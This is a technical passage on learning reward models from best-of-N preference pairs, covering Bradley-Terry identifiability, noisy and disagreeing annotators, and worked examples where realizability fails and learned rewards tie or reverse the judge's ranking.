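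The danger depends on which model reinforcement learning starts from. If training starts from the base distribution and penalizes divergence from it, the optimal model only reweights responses that the base distribution can produce, so d keeps zero probability however high its score. A different starting model may well produce d, and training would then reward or punish it without any evidence from the judge.

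Gaps in the comparisons can leave more additive constants undetermined. If a dataset compares a only with b, and c only with d, adding 10 to the scores of both c and d changes none of the margins in the data. Pukdee and colleagues therefore guarantee recovery only for pairs that are compared in the data. Best-of-N sampling from one base distribution eventually connects all the responses that distribution can produce, but filtering the pairs afterwards can disconnect them.

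### Ties

A judge who breaks ties in favor of the shorter response produces the same pairs as one who values brevity a little, so no analysis of the pairs can tell the two judges apart.

Recording a tie as half a win for each response, as Knox and colleagues do, gives the same expected loss as having the judge toss a fair coin. An explicit tie label still adds information, because an even split among forced choices could also come from people who disagree. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that the binary Bradley-Terry model handles frequent ties poorly, and they propose an extension that accounts for them.

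### How a noisy judge reveals score differences

Now suppose the judge makes mistakes, more often when candidates are close in quality. Given N candidates, the judge picks each with probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$, and the developer rejects one of the other N − 1 at random. The result below follows from this choice model by direct calculation. It is not a theorem from the papers on best-of-N data, which assume a perfect judge.

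Fix a prompt and two different responses, $y$ and $y'$. There are $N(N-1)$ ways to assign them to two positions among the candidates, and the developer rejects a given loser with probability $1/(N-1)$. Hence

$$P(y,y') = N\,P_{\text{base}}(y)\,P_{\text{base}}(y')\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r^*(y)}}{e^{r^*(y)}+e^{r^*(y')}+S}\right],$$

where $S$ is the sum of $e^{r^*}$ over the remaining N − 2 draws, and is zero when N = 2. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ leaves the base probabilities and the denominator unchanged. Only the numerator differs, and it does not depend on the other draws, so

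$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = e^{r^*(y)-r^*(y')}.$$

These are exactly Bradley-Terry odds, with the latent reward as the score. The induced reward therefore equals $r^*$ up to a constant per prompt, for every N and every base distribution that can produce the responses.

The judge's errors reveal how far apart the latent scores are. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, response a beats b in 27% of their pairs. With scores of 0, 9 and 10, it does so about once in 8,100 pairs. A perfect judge would have produced identical data in the two cases. In practice, a developer needs tens of thousands of such pairs to measure a gap of 9 with any confidence, because errors are so rare.

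The scale of the recovered scores depends on how noisy the judge is. If the judge picks a response with probability proportional to $e^{r^*/\tau}$, the induced reward is $r^*/\tau$, so the data cannot distinguish a careful judge (small $\tau$) from one whose scores are widely spaced. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the margins grow without limit and the judge approaches a perfect one.

Whether the data reveal distances also depends on the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise do not reveal them in this way. If a judge compares two responses at a time and picks the worse one 10% of the time, the better response wins by odds of 9 to 1, however far apart the two are. These data give no information about distances. They do not fit the Bradley-Terry model either, because under that model odds of 9 to 1 for b over a and 9 to 1 for c over b would require 81 to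 1 for c over a.

The source of the rejected response also matters here. Pairing the noisy judge's pick with a fresh draw removes the symmetry. For latent scores of 0, 1 and 2, equal base probabilities and N = 2, the induced margins between adjacent scores are 0.52 and 0.34 instead of 1 each.

A good Bradley-Terry fit is weak evidence that the fitted scores are the judge's own, because best-vs-independent pairs from a perfect judge also fit the model exactly, with scores that depend on N and the base distribution. A developer could try to distinguish the two cases by building datasets at several values of N. If the judge follows the noisy choice model and the rejected response is a random other candidate, the fitted margins should be the same at every N.

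### When annotators disagree

Everything so far assumes one judge, but real datasets usually pool the choices of many people, and a single reward function has to average over them somehow. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if every annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices generally do not.

One of their examples has three responses, here called u, v and w. Half the annotators give them latent scores of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half 3, 9 and 4. Overall, u beats w 57% of the time and v beats w only 52% of the time, which suggests that u is better than v. Yet v narrowly beats u when the two are compared directly, so no single set of three scores can match all of these results.

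With unlimited data, the fitted reward ranks each response by its Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. That ranking depends on which alternatives the developer samples. In the example, with u and v equally common, v ranks first when w makes up 2% of the draws and u ranks first when w makes up 4%, although nobody's preferences have changed. The average latent reward is 5 for v and 4.5 for u in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average-reward ranking from anonymous choices.

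The Borda count result concerns comparisons of two sampled responses. For larger candidate sets, the best-of-N formula gives a related answer. If each annotator always picks their favorite of the N candidates, the distribution of winners is the average of the annotators' separate best-of-N distributions, and the best-vs-independent reward is the logarithm of the ratio of this average to the base distribution. For example, suppose there are three equally common responses, a, b and c. Suppose also that 45% of annotators rank them a < b < c, 45% rank them in reverse, and the remaining 10% put b first, with half of that group putting a second and half putting c second.

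| N | Share of wins for a | Share of wins for b | Share of wins for c | Induced ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2% | 35.6% | 32.2% | b first |
| 4 | 37.7% | 24.7% | 37.7% | b last |

Doubling N moves b from first place to last. At N = 2, the ratio is twice the Borda count, which favors a response that everybody finds acceptable. With very many candidates, nearly every annotator's overall favorite is in the set, so the wins approach a vote in which each person names one response. The guarantee that the induced reward preserves the order assumes that there is a single order.

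Pooled choices can even hide whether people disagree. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider an even split between two responses. Anonymous forced choices look the same whether the split comes from people who each choose at random, from two equally large camps with firm and opposite views, or from people who have no preference but must pick something.

Asking the same person twice reveals whether annotators are split into opposing camps, because different people then disagree half the time while each person repeats their own answer. Letting people abstain reveals who has no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that their model needs both kinds of data to distinguish every case. Their experiments use only synthetic data built to match the theory, so they don't show how common each case is among real annotators.

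### What a choice among three responses adds

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) models people who score responses by weighting known features, such as length or formality, differently. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights, every pairwise comparison comes out 50–50. One comparison per person cannot distinguish this population from one that is indifferent to everything, however many people take part.

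A choice among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the people give three responses scores of −3, 0 and 3, the other half give them 3, 0 and −3, and everyone chooses with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The middle response wins only about 5% of the time, while an indifferent population would pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person, from unlimited people, identifies the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires sufficiently varied features, weights that are independent of the responses on offer, and a distribution without extremely heavy tails. Many varied pairs from each person would also identify the distribution, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

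They tested the idea on simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites, with one choice per user. Their method groups users by inferred type and trains a language model for each group. For the opposite personalities, the best-matching models predicted preferences with 58% accuracy after three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after pairs. For a third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65% compared with 63%. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices left most of the gap to that accuracy.

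In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without assuming known features. They model people's scores for $n$ items as jointly Gaussian, so that liking one item can predict liking another. For three or more items, infinitely many such models match any given set of pairwise results. Best-of-three choices determine the means and correlations once a convention fixes the overall shift and scale. The number of choices required for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is close to the best possible. The proven bound also contains a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the probability of every ordering of three items. Since $\gamma$ is at most 1/6, that factor exceeds $10^{18}$, so the bound shows how the required number of choices grows but is too large to use as a sample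 size.

A best-of-N judge with N ≥ 3 already makes the kind of choice these theorems require. But developers usually save only a preference pair, made up of the winner and one loser, and discard the other candidates and often any record of who chose. A developer who expects annotators to disagree could store the full candidate set and an anonymous annotator code at almost no extra cost.

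## When the induced reward belongs to the hypothesis class

With enough best-vs-independent pairs, training brings a reward model close to the in-class minimizer. The induced reward provably ranks responses as the judge does, but it can differ from that minimizer. The accuracy theorem of Pukdee and colleagues therefore assumes realizability, which makes the two functions equal up to a constant per prompt. Under this assumption, the theorem guarantees that the trained model ranks at least a certain share of test pairs correctly.

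The loss depends only on margins, so $\mathcal{H}$ counts as containing the induced reward if one of its functions has the same margins as that reward on every pair that occurs in the data.

### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

A developer who calls a hypothesis class "rich enough" could mean that it contains the latent reward, some function with the correct order, or the induced reward. The theorem assumes realizability in the third sense.

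The table shows whether some small classes meet each of the three conditions. It uses the example with equally common responses a, b and c, latent scores of 0, 1 and 2, and best-vs-independent pairs with N = 2. The induced scores, shifted so that a scores 0, are 0, log 3 and log 5, or about 0, 1.10 and 1.61. Each class consists of all multiples of one set of scores.

| Scores of a, b, c | Contains the latent reward | Contains a correctly ordered function | Contains the induced reward |
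|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 0, log 3, log 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 10 | no | yes | no |
| 0, 2, 1 | no | no | no |

The latent reward and the induced reward are both correctly ordered, so a hypothesis class that contains either one contains a correctly ordered function. A class that contains a correctly ordered function need not contain either reward, and a class that contains one of the rewards need not contain the other.

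Like the length-based reward model described earlier, the class in the top row contains the judge's own scores but not the induced reward, because its gaps are equal and the induced gaps are 1.10 and 0.51. Changing N doesn't help as long as the three responses are equally common. Equal gaps would require $(2^N-1)^2 = 3^N - 2^N$, but the left side is larger at N = 2 (9 against 5) and N = 3 (49 against 19), and it stays larger for all higher N.

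Changing the base distribution can bring the induced reward into the class. Suppose the language model writes a and b with probability 1/7 each, and c with probability 5/7. At N = 2, the ratios of best-of-N to base probability are 1/7, 3/7 and 9/7. Both gaps are log 3, so the class contains the induced reward. At N = 3, the ratios become 1/49, 7/49 and 67/49, the gaps are 1.95 and 2.26, and the induced reward is outside the class again. The judge, the responses and the reward model are the same throughout, so realizability here depends on the language model and on N.

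The latent and induced rewards coincide for some data, such as best-vs-random pairs from the noisy judge described earlier. They may differ when a perfect judge makes the best-of-N selection.

### What membership requires in different classes

The most permissive class gives each prompt-response pair its own freely chosen score. It contains every function, including the induced reward for any N and any base distribution. This works for ranking a few dozen items but is unworkable for text, because there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the comparisons do not constrain the score of a response that never appears in them.

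Linear classes compute scores as $w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and training chooses the weights $w$. Membership requires a single $w$ that satisfies

$$w^\top\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big) = r_{\text{BI}}(x,y)-r_{\text{BI}}(x,y')$$

for every prompt and every pair of responses. A prompt with $m$ possible responses contributes $m-1$ independent equations. The frozen Llama-3.1-8B model in the UltraFeedback experiments supplies 4,096 features. Even if each prompt had only three possible responses, 2,048 prompts would produce as many equations as there are weights, and UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts. Beyond that point the equations have a solution only if the induced margins follow the features in a regular way.

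There is good reason to doubt that the induced reward belongs to the hypothesis class. Its margins depend on what the base distribution produces for each prompt, and the features may not reflect that. Suppose the class has one feature, which is 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics question and 0 for a wrong one, and the judge cares only about correctness and breaks ties at random. The ratio of best-of-N to base probability for tied responses is $(F^N-(F^-)^N)/(F-F^-)$, which *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also derives. With N = 4, the margin of a correct answer over a wrong one is 9.04 on a question that the base model gets right 95% of the time, and 1.46 on one it gets right 5% of the time. The margin is larger on the easy question because a wrong answer wins only if all four candidates are wrong, which is very rare there. A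 reward with a single weight must give both questions the same margin. The induced reward is therefore outside the class, even though the class contains the latent reward and any positive weight ranks every pair correctly. To match the induced reward, a reward model would have to depend on how hard each question is for the base model, which is odd for a function meant to measure the quality of answers.

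For long texts, where repeated draws are negligible, changing N is less of a problem for linear classes. The induced reward is then $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant, so a different N only rescales it, and a linear class contains every multiple of its members. A change of base distribution is more serious because it changes $F$. Suppose a new model writes the same responses as the old one half the time and something worse than all of them the other half. Responses at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles move to the 55th, 75th and 95th. The reward gap between the lower two was 2.7 times the gap between the upper two, and is now only 1.3 times as large. Rescaling cannot produce this change, because it multiplies both gaps by the same factor.

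The same formula shows when a linear class that contains the latent reward must also contain the induced one. This happens if $\log F$ is a linear function of the latent score, which requires the gap between the best possible score and the scores of base responses to follow an exponential distribution. Bell-shaped score distributions don't meet this condition. For example, if latent scores are normally distributed and N = 2, the induced margin between a response two standard deviations below the mean and one at the mean is 3.09, but the margin between a response at the mean and one two standard deviations above it is only 0.67.

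Neural networks are more flexible, and a large enough one can approximate any finite list of scores. It is usually impossible to check whether a particular architecture contains a particular induced reward, though sometimes a simple property rules it out. In the synthetic experiments of Pukdee and colleagues, the latent reward is the cosine similarity between two outputs of a small two-layer network, so it lies between −1 and 1. The trained reward model uses the same architecture. Each prompt has 16 equally common responses, so at N = 2 the induced reward of the best response exceeds that of the worst by log 31, or 3.43. If the trained model's score is also a plain cosine similarity, no two of its scores can differ by more than 2. In that case, the class contains the latent reward by design but not the induced reward, so the accuracy theorem does not cover the experiment.

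The theorem also assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in $\mathcal{H}$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$. Free scores and linear classes are convex. Networks of a fixed size generally are not, because averaging two of them can require a network twice as wide. Convexity is unnecessary when realizability holds. Its role is to guarantee that the first-order change in the loss is never negative when moving from the in-class minimizer towards another function in the class. Under realizability, the induced reward is in the class and matches every conditional preference exactly, so this change is zero whether or not the class is convex. The earlier theorem of Pukdee and colleagues for the realizable case therefore does not assume convexity.

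### A fixed bound and a growing N

The accuracy theorem also requires every function in $\mathcal{H}$ to have scores between $-B$ and $B$ for some constant $B$. A function's scores for two responses can therefore differ by at most $2B$, even if the class is otherwise unrestricted. But induced margins grow roughly in proportion to $N$, so any fixed bound excludes the induced reward once $N$ is large enough.

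In the three-response example with equal base probabilities, the range of the induced reward is the margin of c over a:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(c)}{P_{\text{BoN}}(a)} = \log\frac{1-(2/3)^N}{(1/3)^N} = \log\left(3^N-2^N\right).$$

The table compares this range with the range of 2 allowed by a class with $B = 1$. The last column gives a factor in the theorem's error term, calculated for the smallest $B$ that would fit the induced reward.

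| N | Range of the induced reward | Fits in a range of 2 | Error factor at the smallest sufficient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 | yes | 7.2 |
| 3 | 2.94 | no | 21 |
| 4 | 4.17 | no | 67 |
| 8 | 8.75 | no | 6,307 |

Of these values of N, the induced reward fits only at N = 2, and only for some base distributions. If the language model produces c 80% of the time and a and b 10% each, the range at N = 2 is log 12, or 2.48, and the induced reward no longer fits. Changing the source of the rejected response can also make the range too large. Best-vs-worst-independent pairs double the range in the equal-probability example, to 3.22 at N = 2.

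The problem is much worse for real text. If the worst possible response has base probability $p$, its best-of-N probability is $p^N$, and the range of the induced reward is at least $(N-1)\log(1/p)$. A terrible response with probability $10^{-50}$ makes the range at least 115 at N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues assume finitely many responses, so a finite bound always exists, but it can be extremely large. If no single response has positive probability, there is no finite bound. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the ratio of best-of-N to base density is then $NF^{N-1}$, and the logarithm of this ratio has no lower limit as $F$ approaches zero.

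How much a violation matters depends on how many responses it affects. In the continuous case, the induced score of a response is more than $R$ points below the top when its percentile is below $e^{-R/(N-1)}$. A range of 10 is generous, since a margin of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. The share of base responses more than 10 points below the top is 0.005% at N = 2, 3.6% at N = 4, 24% at N = 8 and 51% at N = 16. With few candidates, a class with this range therefore fails only on responses that hardly ever occur, but with 16 it cannot express the margin between an excellent response and a typical one.

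The obvious remedy is a larger $B$, and the last column of the table shows what it costs. The proof has to convert a small excess in loss into a small error in margins, which works well only where the loss curves steeply. At a margin of $\Delta$ the curvature is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, and it is smallest at the largest margin that the class allows, $2B$. The error term is therefore multiplied by

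$$\frac{1}{\sigma(2B)\,(1-\sigma(2B))} = e^{2B} + 2 + e^{-2B}.$$

The theorem also divides its error term by $N^2$, because larger margins leave room for larger errors. From N = 2 to N = 8, $N^2$ grows 16-fold, while the factor in the table grows 876-fold. The guarantee therefore gets weaker if $B$ grows just enough to keep the induced reward in the class.

Pukdee and colleagues interpret their theorem as a trade-off in N for a fixed class. A larger N widens the margins, but it also concentrates the training comparisons on the best responses. They recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce. Their interpretation is valid only until N is large enough that the induced reward leaves the class. The recommendation may still be good, since the theorem guarantees only a minimum level of performance and a real model may do far better, but for large N it needs support from experiments.

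### Assuming a known reward class or a known demonstrator class

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two similar assumptions for learning from demonstrations, where the learner sees one good answer to each question and no rejected answers or scores. Under the reward-class assumption, the true reward belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$, and the demonstrator may behave in any way. Under the demonstrator-class assumption, the demonstrator's policy, meaning the probability of each answer to each question, belongs to a known class $\Pi$, and the reward can be anything.

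Assuming that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the latent reward is a reward-class assumption, whereas realizability for best-vs-independent pairs is closer to a demonstrator-class assumption. Each function $r$ in $\mathcal{H}$ defines a policy proportional to $P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains the induced reward exactly when one of these policies is $P_{\text{BoN}}$, the distribution of the judge's picks. Realizability is therefore an assumption about how the data were generated, including N and the base distribution, as well as about what the judge values.

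When the demonstrator is known to belong to a policy class $\Pi$, the learner can simply use maximum likelihood, which selects the policy in $\Pi$ that gives the observed answers the highest probability. Building on earlier work, Joshi and colleagues show that if the demonstrator is optimal, the average reward of a policy learned from $m$ demonstrations falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the bound weakens to the square root of this quantity, or 0.10. The first bound holds for any reward for which the demonstrator is optimal, because the learner copies the demonstrator's behavior.

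Maximum likelihood can fail if only the reward class is known. Suppose the true reward accepts 101 answers to a question, a rival reward accepts 100, and the demonstrator always gives the one answer they share. A natural approach is to represent each reward by the policy that picks uniformly among the answers it accepts. The true reward's policy gives each demonstration a probability of 1/101 and the rival's gives it 1/100, so maximum likelihood selects the rival however many demonstrations there are. The selected policy is wrong 99% of the time. This happens because the demonstrator's policy is not among the policies representing the rewards, even though the true reward is in the reward class.

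A larger policy class that includes every possible way of giving correct answers would contain the demonstrator, as the assumption requires, but would give the learner no information about new questions. Joshi and colleagues consider two rewards, one under which only answer 0 is correct and one under which both 0 and 1 are correct. If the first is the true reward, every demonstration shows 0, which is consistent with both rewards. Maximum likelihood can then select a policy that answers 1 on a question that did not appear in training. A reward model with a free score for every response is similarly uninformative about new questions.

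Their own method does work with a known reward class. It gives every reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ a starting weight of 1 and answers each question with the response that has the most weighted support. After seeing the demonstrated answer, it removes every reward function that rejects that answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's answer. Because the learner's answer had the most support, the doubling never adds more weight than the removal takes away, so the total never exceeds its initial value of $|\mathcal{R}|$. If the demonstrations are always correct, the true reward is never removed and its weight doubles with every mistake. The learner therefore makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, which means no more than 19 for a million reward functions.

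Joshi and colleagues prove that, for optimal demonstrators, assuming a reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a policy class. Any class of policies can be converted into a class of rewards that is no larger, by giving each policy a reward that accepts every response the policy has a positive probability of producing. Converting rewards into policies can produce a much larger class, since a question with ten correct answers already allows 1,023 policies that choose uniformly from some nonempty subset of them. This comparison does not carry over to best-of-N data, because the best of N candidates is often not the best possible response. The small classes above show that neither assumption implies the other in that setting.

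A version of the method for imperfect demonstrators could still use the judge's picks as demonstrations. With latent scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 for a, b and c, the picks average 0.72 at N = 2, compared with 0.5 for the base distribution. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the latent reward, the learner's average approaches at least 0.72 as the number of demonstrations grows, and this kind of guarantee holds for any N and any base distribution. The method does not need to identify the latent reward, because it aims to do at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the class at once. However, it produces a policy instead of a reward model, does not use the rejected responses, and keeps a weight for every function in the class, which is infeasible for a neural network.

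Imperfect demonstrators also slow learning. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner that gives one answer per question can need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's average reward. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time, the learner must find out which answer the demonstrator slightly favors to come within 0.01 of that rate, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner credited for the better of two answers can return both. With two or more answers per question, the requirement falls to the order of $1/\varepsilon$ for any demonstrator, provided that the reward class is known and finite.

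## How the ranking fails when the induced reward lies outside the class

If the hypothesis class doesn't contain the induced reward, the training loss still falls and levels off, and with enough pairs the reward model approaches the in-class minimizer. That function may rank every response as the judge does, tie responses that the judge separates, or rank a worse response above a better one. The outcome depends on the features, the range of the scores, N and the base distribution.

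### The closest preference distribution in the class

For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to one prompt, let $M$ be their share of the dataset, $\omega$ the fraction of their pairs in which $y$ is the chosen response, as before, and $p = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ the fraction that the reward function predicts. Adding and subtracting $\omega\log\omega+(1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$ in the average loss for these pairs splits it into a part that doesn't involve the reward function and the Kullback-Leibler divergence

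$$\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,p)=\omega\log\frac{\omega}{p}+(1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-p}.$$

Weighting each pair of responses by its share $M$ and summing gives the decomposition that Pukdee and colleagues prove:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(r)=\text{constant}+\sum_{\{y,y'\}}M(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y')\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big).$$

With several prompts, the sum also runs over the prompts. The minimizer is therefore the function in the class whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, when each pair of responses is weighted by how often the dataset compares them.

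A model's prediction can be close in this sense and still get the order wrong. If $y$ wins 51% of its pairs with $y'$ and the model predicts 49%, the order is wrong but the divergence is only 0.0008. If $y$ wins 99% and the model predicts 90%, the order is right but the divergence is 0.071, nearly 90 times as large. When no reward in the class fits both pairs exactly, minimizing the divergence can therefore reverse the order of the first pair to fit the second more closely.

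The derivative of the loss gives a simple way to check whether a set of scores is optimal. With respect to the score of one response $y$, it is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_P}{\partial r(y)}=\sum_{y'}M(y,y')\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))-\omega(y\succ y')\big],$$

the share of pairs that the model predicts $y$ will win minus the share that it does win. If every score is free, the best fit matches the total wins of every response, even when it can't match the individual pairs.

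Direct preference optimization makes a similar projection without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities define the rewards, so its architecture also limits the class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the method projects the true reward onto this class, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. When the true reward is outside the class, changing those numbers can change the resulting policy. The policy can reverse a preference or have a lower average reward than the starting model.

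### One feature that rises with the latent reward

The learned reward always preserves the order of the responses to each prompt when the class has one feature $\phi(x,y)$, which rises with the latent reward among those responses, and training chooses only its weight $w$. Let $d=\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)$ be the feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is $\mathbb{E}[\log(1+e^{-wd})]$, and its slope at $w=0$ is $-\mathbb{E}[d]/2$.

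To find the sign of $\mathbb{E}[d]$, take the pairs that contain a better response $y$ and a worse response $y'$. The average of $d$ over these pairs is

$$(2\omega(y\succ y')-1)\,\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big).$$

In best-vs-independent data, the better response wins more than half of the pairs, so the first factor is positive. The second factor is positive because the feature increases with the latent reward. So $\mathbb{E}[d]>0$, and the loss is decreasing at $w=0$. Since the loss is convex in $w$, its minimum is at a positive weight, and any positive weight ranks the responses in the same order as the judge.

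The argument holds for every $N \ge 2$ and every base distribution, even if the size of $w$ is capped. It explains why the length-based reward model described earlier got the order right even though its margins were wrong.

### A tie caused by a limited range

The tie and reversal examples below are calculated directly from the best-of-N probabilities of Pukdee and colleagues, and neither comes from a paper.

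Suppose the three equally common responses from earlier, a, b and c from worst to best, are compared in best-vs-independent pairs, and the class contains every assignment of scores between −1 and 1. This class is convex and contains many functions that order the responses correctly, such as the one that scores them −1, 0 and 1. But its scores can differ by at most 2, which, as shown earlier, is enough for the induced reward only at N = 2.

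For N ≥ 3, the fitted reward is −1 for a and 1 for c, leaving only b's value to determine. The table gives the margin of b over a in the induced reward and in the fitted reward.

| N | Induced margin of b over a | Fitted margin of b over a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 4.14 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 4.84 | 0 |

The induced margin between b and a keeps growing with N, but the fitted margin shrinks after N = 3 and disappears at N = 7. At N = 7, b wins 127 of every 128 pairs with a, but those pairs make up only 2.9% of the dataset. Half of the dataset consists of pairs of b and c, and c wins 94% of them. With a range of 2, the model can predict at most 88%, so minimizing the loss pushes b as far below c as possible, which gives it the same reward as a.

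The derivative shows that the tie is optimal at N = 7. Out of every 4,374 pairs, scores of −1, −1 and 1 predict 310 wins for a, 325 for b and 3,740 for c, while the actual numbers are 2, 254 and 4,118. Lowering the score of a or b, or raising that of c, would reduce the loss, but all three are at their limits. Because the loss is convex, no other scores in the class do better. At N = 6, the same tied scores predict 119 wins for b out of 1,458 pairs, but b actually wins 126, so the fit still places b slightly above a.

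The tie remains for larger N because, in the condition for b, the term for b's pairs with c grows like $3^N$, while b's actual wins grow only like $2^N$. More data can't help either, because these are already the results for unlimited data.

Limiting the weights of a linear model can reverse the order of two responses, which is worse than tying them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one consistent judge and a weight vector of length 1. In one numerical version, three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the judge weights the features by 0.5 and 1. The judge's scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the third response is slightly better than the second. The loss is smallest with weights close to (1, 0), which give scores of about 1, 0 and −0.01 and so rank the third response below the second.

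Hollender and Kraiczy interpret the length limit as a budget, nearly all of which goes to the comparisons with the first response, where the feature differences are a hundred times larger. They argue that disagreement among judges can create a similar budget without an explicit limit, because the loss then penalizes large margins in either direction. In best-vs-independent data, wrong-order pairs have this effect even with a perfect judge.

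### A reversal in a linear class

A linear class can reverse responses without any limit on its weights. Let a, b, c and d be four equally common responses, from worst to best, with two features each:

| Response | Features | Score with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | (−1, 0) | $-w_1$ |
| b | (0, −1) | $-w_2$ |
| c | (−0.625, −0.3125) | $-0.625w_1-0.3125w_2$ |
| d | (0, 0) | 0 |

Weights of (1.07, 1.06) give scores of −1.07, −1.06, −1.00 and 0, so the class contains a correctly ordered function. The class does not contain the induced reward for the values of N below, because the score of c depends on those of a and b. Fitting the weights to unlimited best-vs-independent pairs gives the following results.

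| N | Fitted weights | Scores of a, b, c, d | Errors in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1.17, 0.65) | −1.17, −0.65, −0.94, 0 | b above c |
| 4 | (2.06, 1.92) | −2.06, −1.92, −1.89, 0 | none |
| 8 | (3.22, 3.86) | −3.217, −3.864, −3.218, 0 | a above b and c |

At N = 8 the worst response, a, ranks second. Its lead over c is only 0.001, but its lead over b is 0.65, a predicted win rate of 66%. In the data, a beats b in only one of every 256 pairs.

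The next table shows where this error comes from. Percentages refer to the share of pairs won by the better response.

| Pair | Share of the dataset | True win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over a | 0.1% | 99.6% | 34.4% |
| c over a | 3.2% | 99.98% | 49.97% |
| d over a | 30.0% | 99.998% | 96.1% |
| c over b | 3.3% | 96.1% | 65.6% |
| d over b | 30.1% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| d over c | 33.2% | 90.3% | 96.2% |

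About 93% of the pairs contain d, so the quality of the fit depends mostly on the distances from d. To match the data, a and b must be far below d, but c must be only 2.24 below it. Lowering a by one point lowers c by 0.625, while lowering b by one point lowers c by only 0.3125. Lowering b therefore reduces the loss with less effect on c, and the fit places b below a. Only about one pair in 770 would reveal this mistake.

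At the optimum in a linear class, the errors in the number of wins sum to zero when weighted by each feature. Out of every 196,608 pairs, the N = 8 fit predicts about 5,592 too many wins for a, 2,796 too many for b and 8,947 too few for c. The weighted sums are $-5{,}592+0.625\times 8{,}947$ for the first feature and $-2{,}796+0.3125\times 8{,}947$ for the second, both zero up to rounding. The loss is strictly convex in the two weights, so this fit is the only minimum.

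Weights of (3.45, 3.42) rank all four responses correctly with an average loss of 0.180, slightly above the fit's 0.178. A developer who saw only these two losses would choose the fit, which ranks the responses incorrectly.

The features in this example were chosen to make the ranking fail, and only a narrow wedge of weights, with $w_2$ between 0.91 and 1 times $w_1$, orders the responses correctly. How often real features behave like this would have to be measured. But the example shows that the accuracy theorem for best-vs-independent pairs would be false without the realizability assumption. If the weights are limited to between −4 and 4, the class is convex and bounded, and the fit stays the same. All the theorem's conditions except realizability then hold, but the reward model still ranks two of the six pairs incorrectly, however much data it is trained on.

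Choosing N is also harder without realizability, because N affects the order of the target itself. In these results, the ranking is wrong at N = 2, correct at N = 4, and wrong again at N = 8. With realizability, the target's order is correct at every N, and N affects only how much data the reward model needs.

### The error bound without realizability

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't assume realizability. Write $\hat r$ for the trained reward model, $r_{\mathcal H}$ for the in-class minimizer and $r_{\text{ind}}$ for the induced reward. For $n$ training pairs, scores between $-B$ and $B$, and a test distribution $Q$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

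$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r_{\text{ind}}})^2\big]\lesssim\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{\varepsilon^2}{c_B^2}+\frac{1}{c_B}\left(\mathfrak{R}_n+M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta_{r_{\mathcal H}}-\Delta_{r_{\text{ind}}})^2\big].$$

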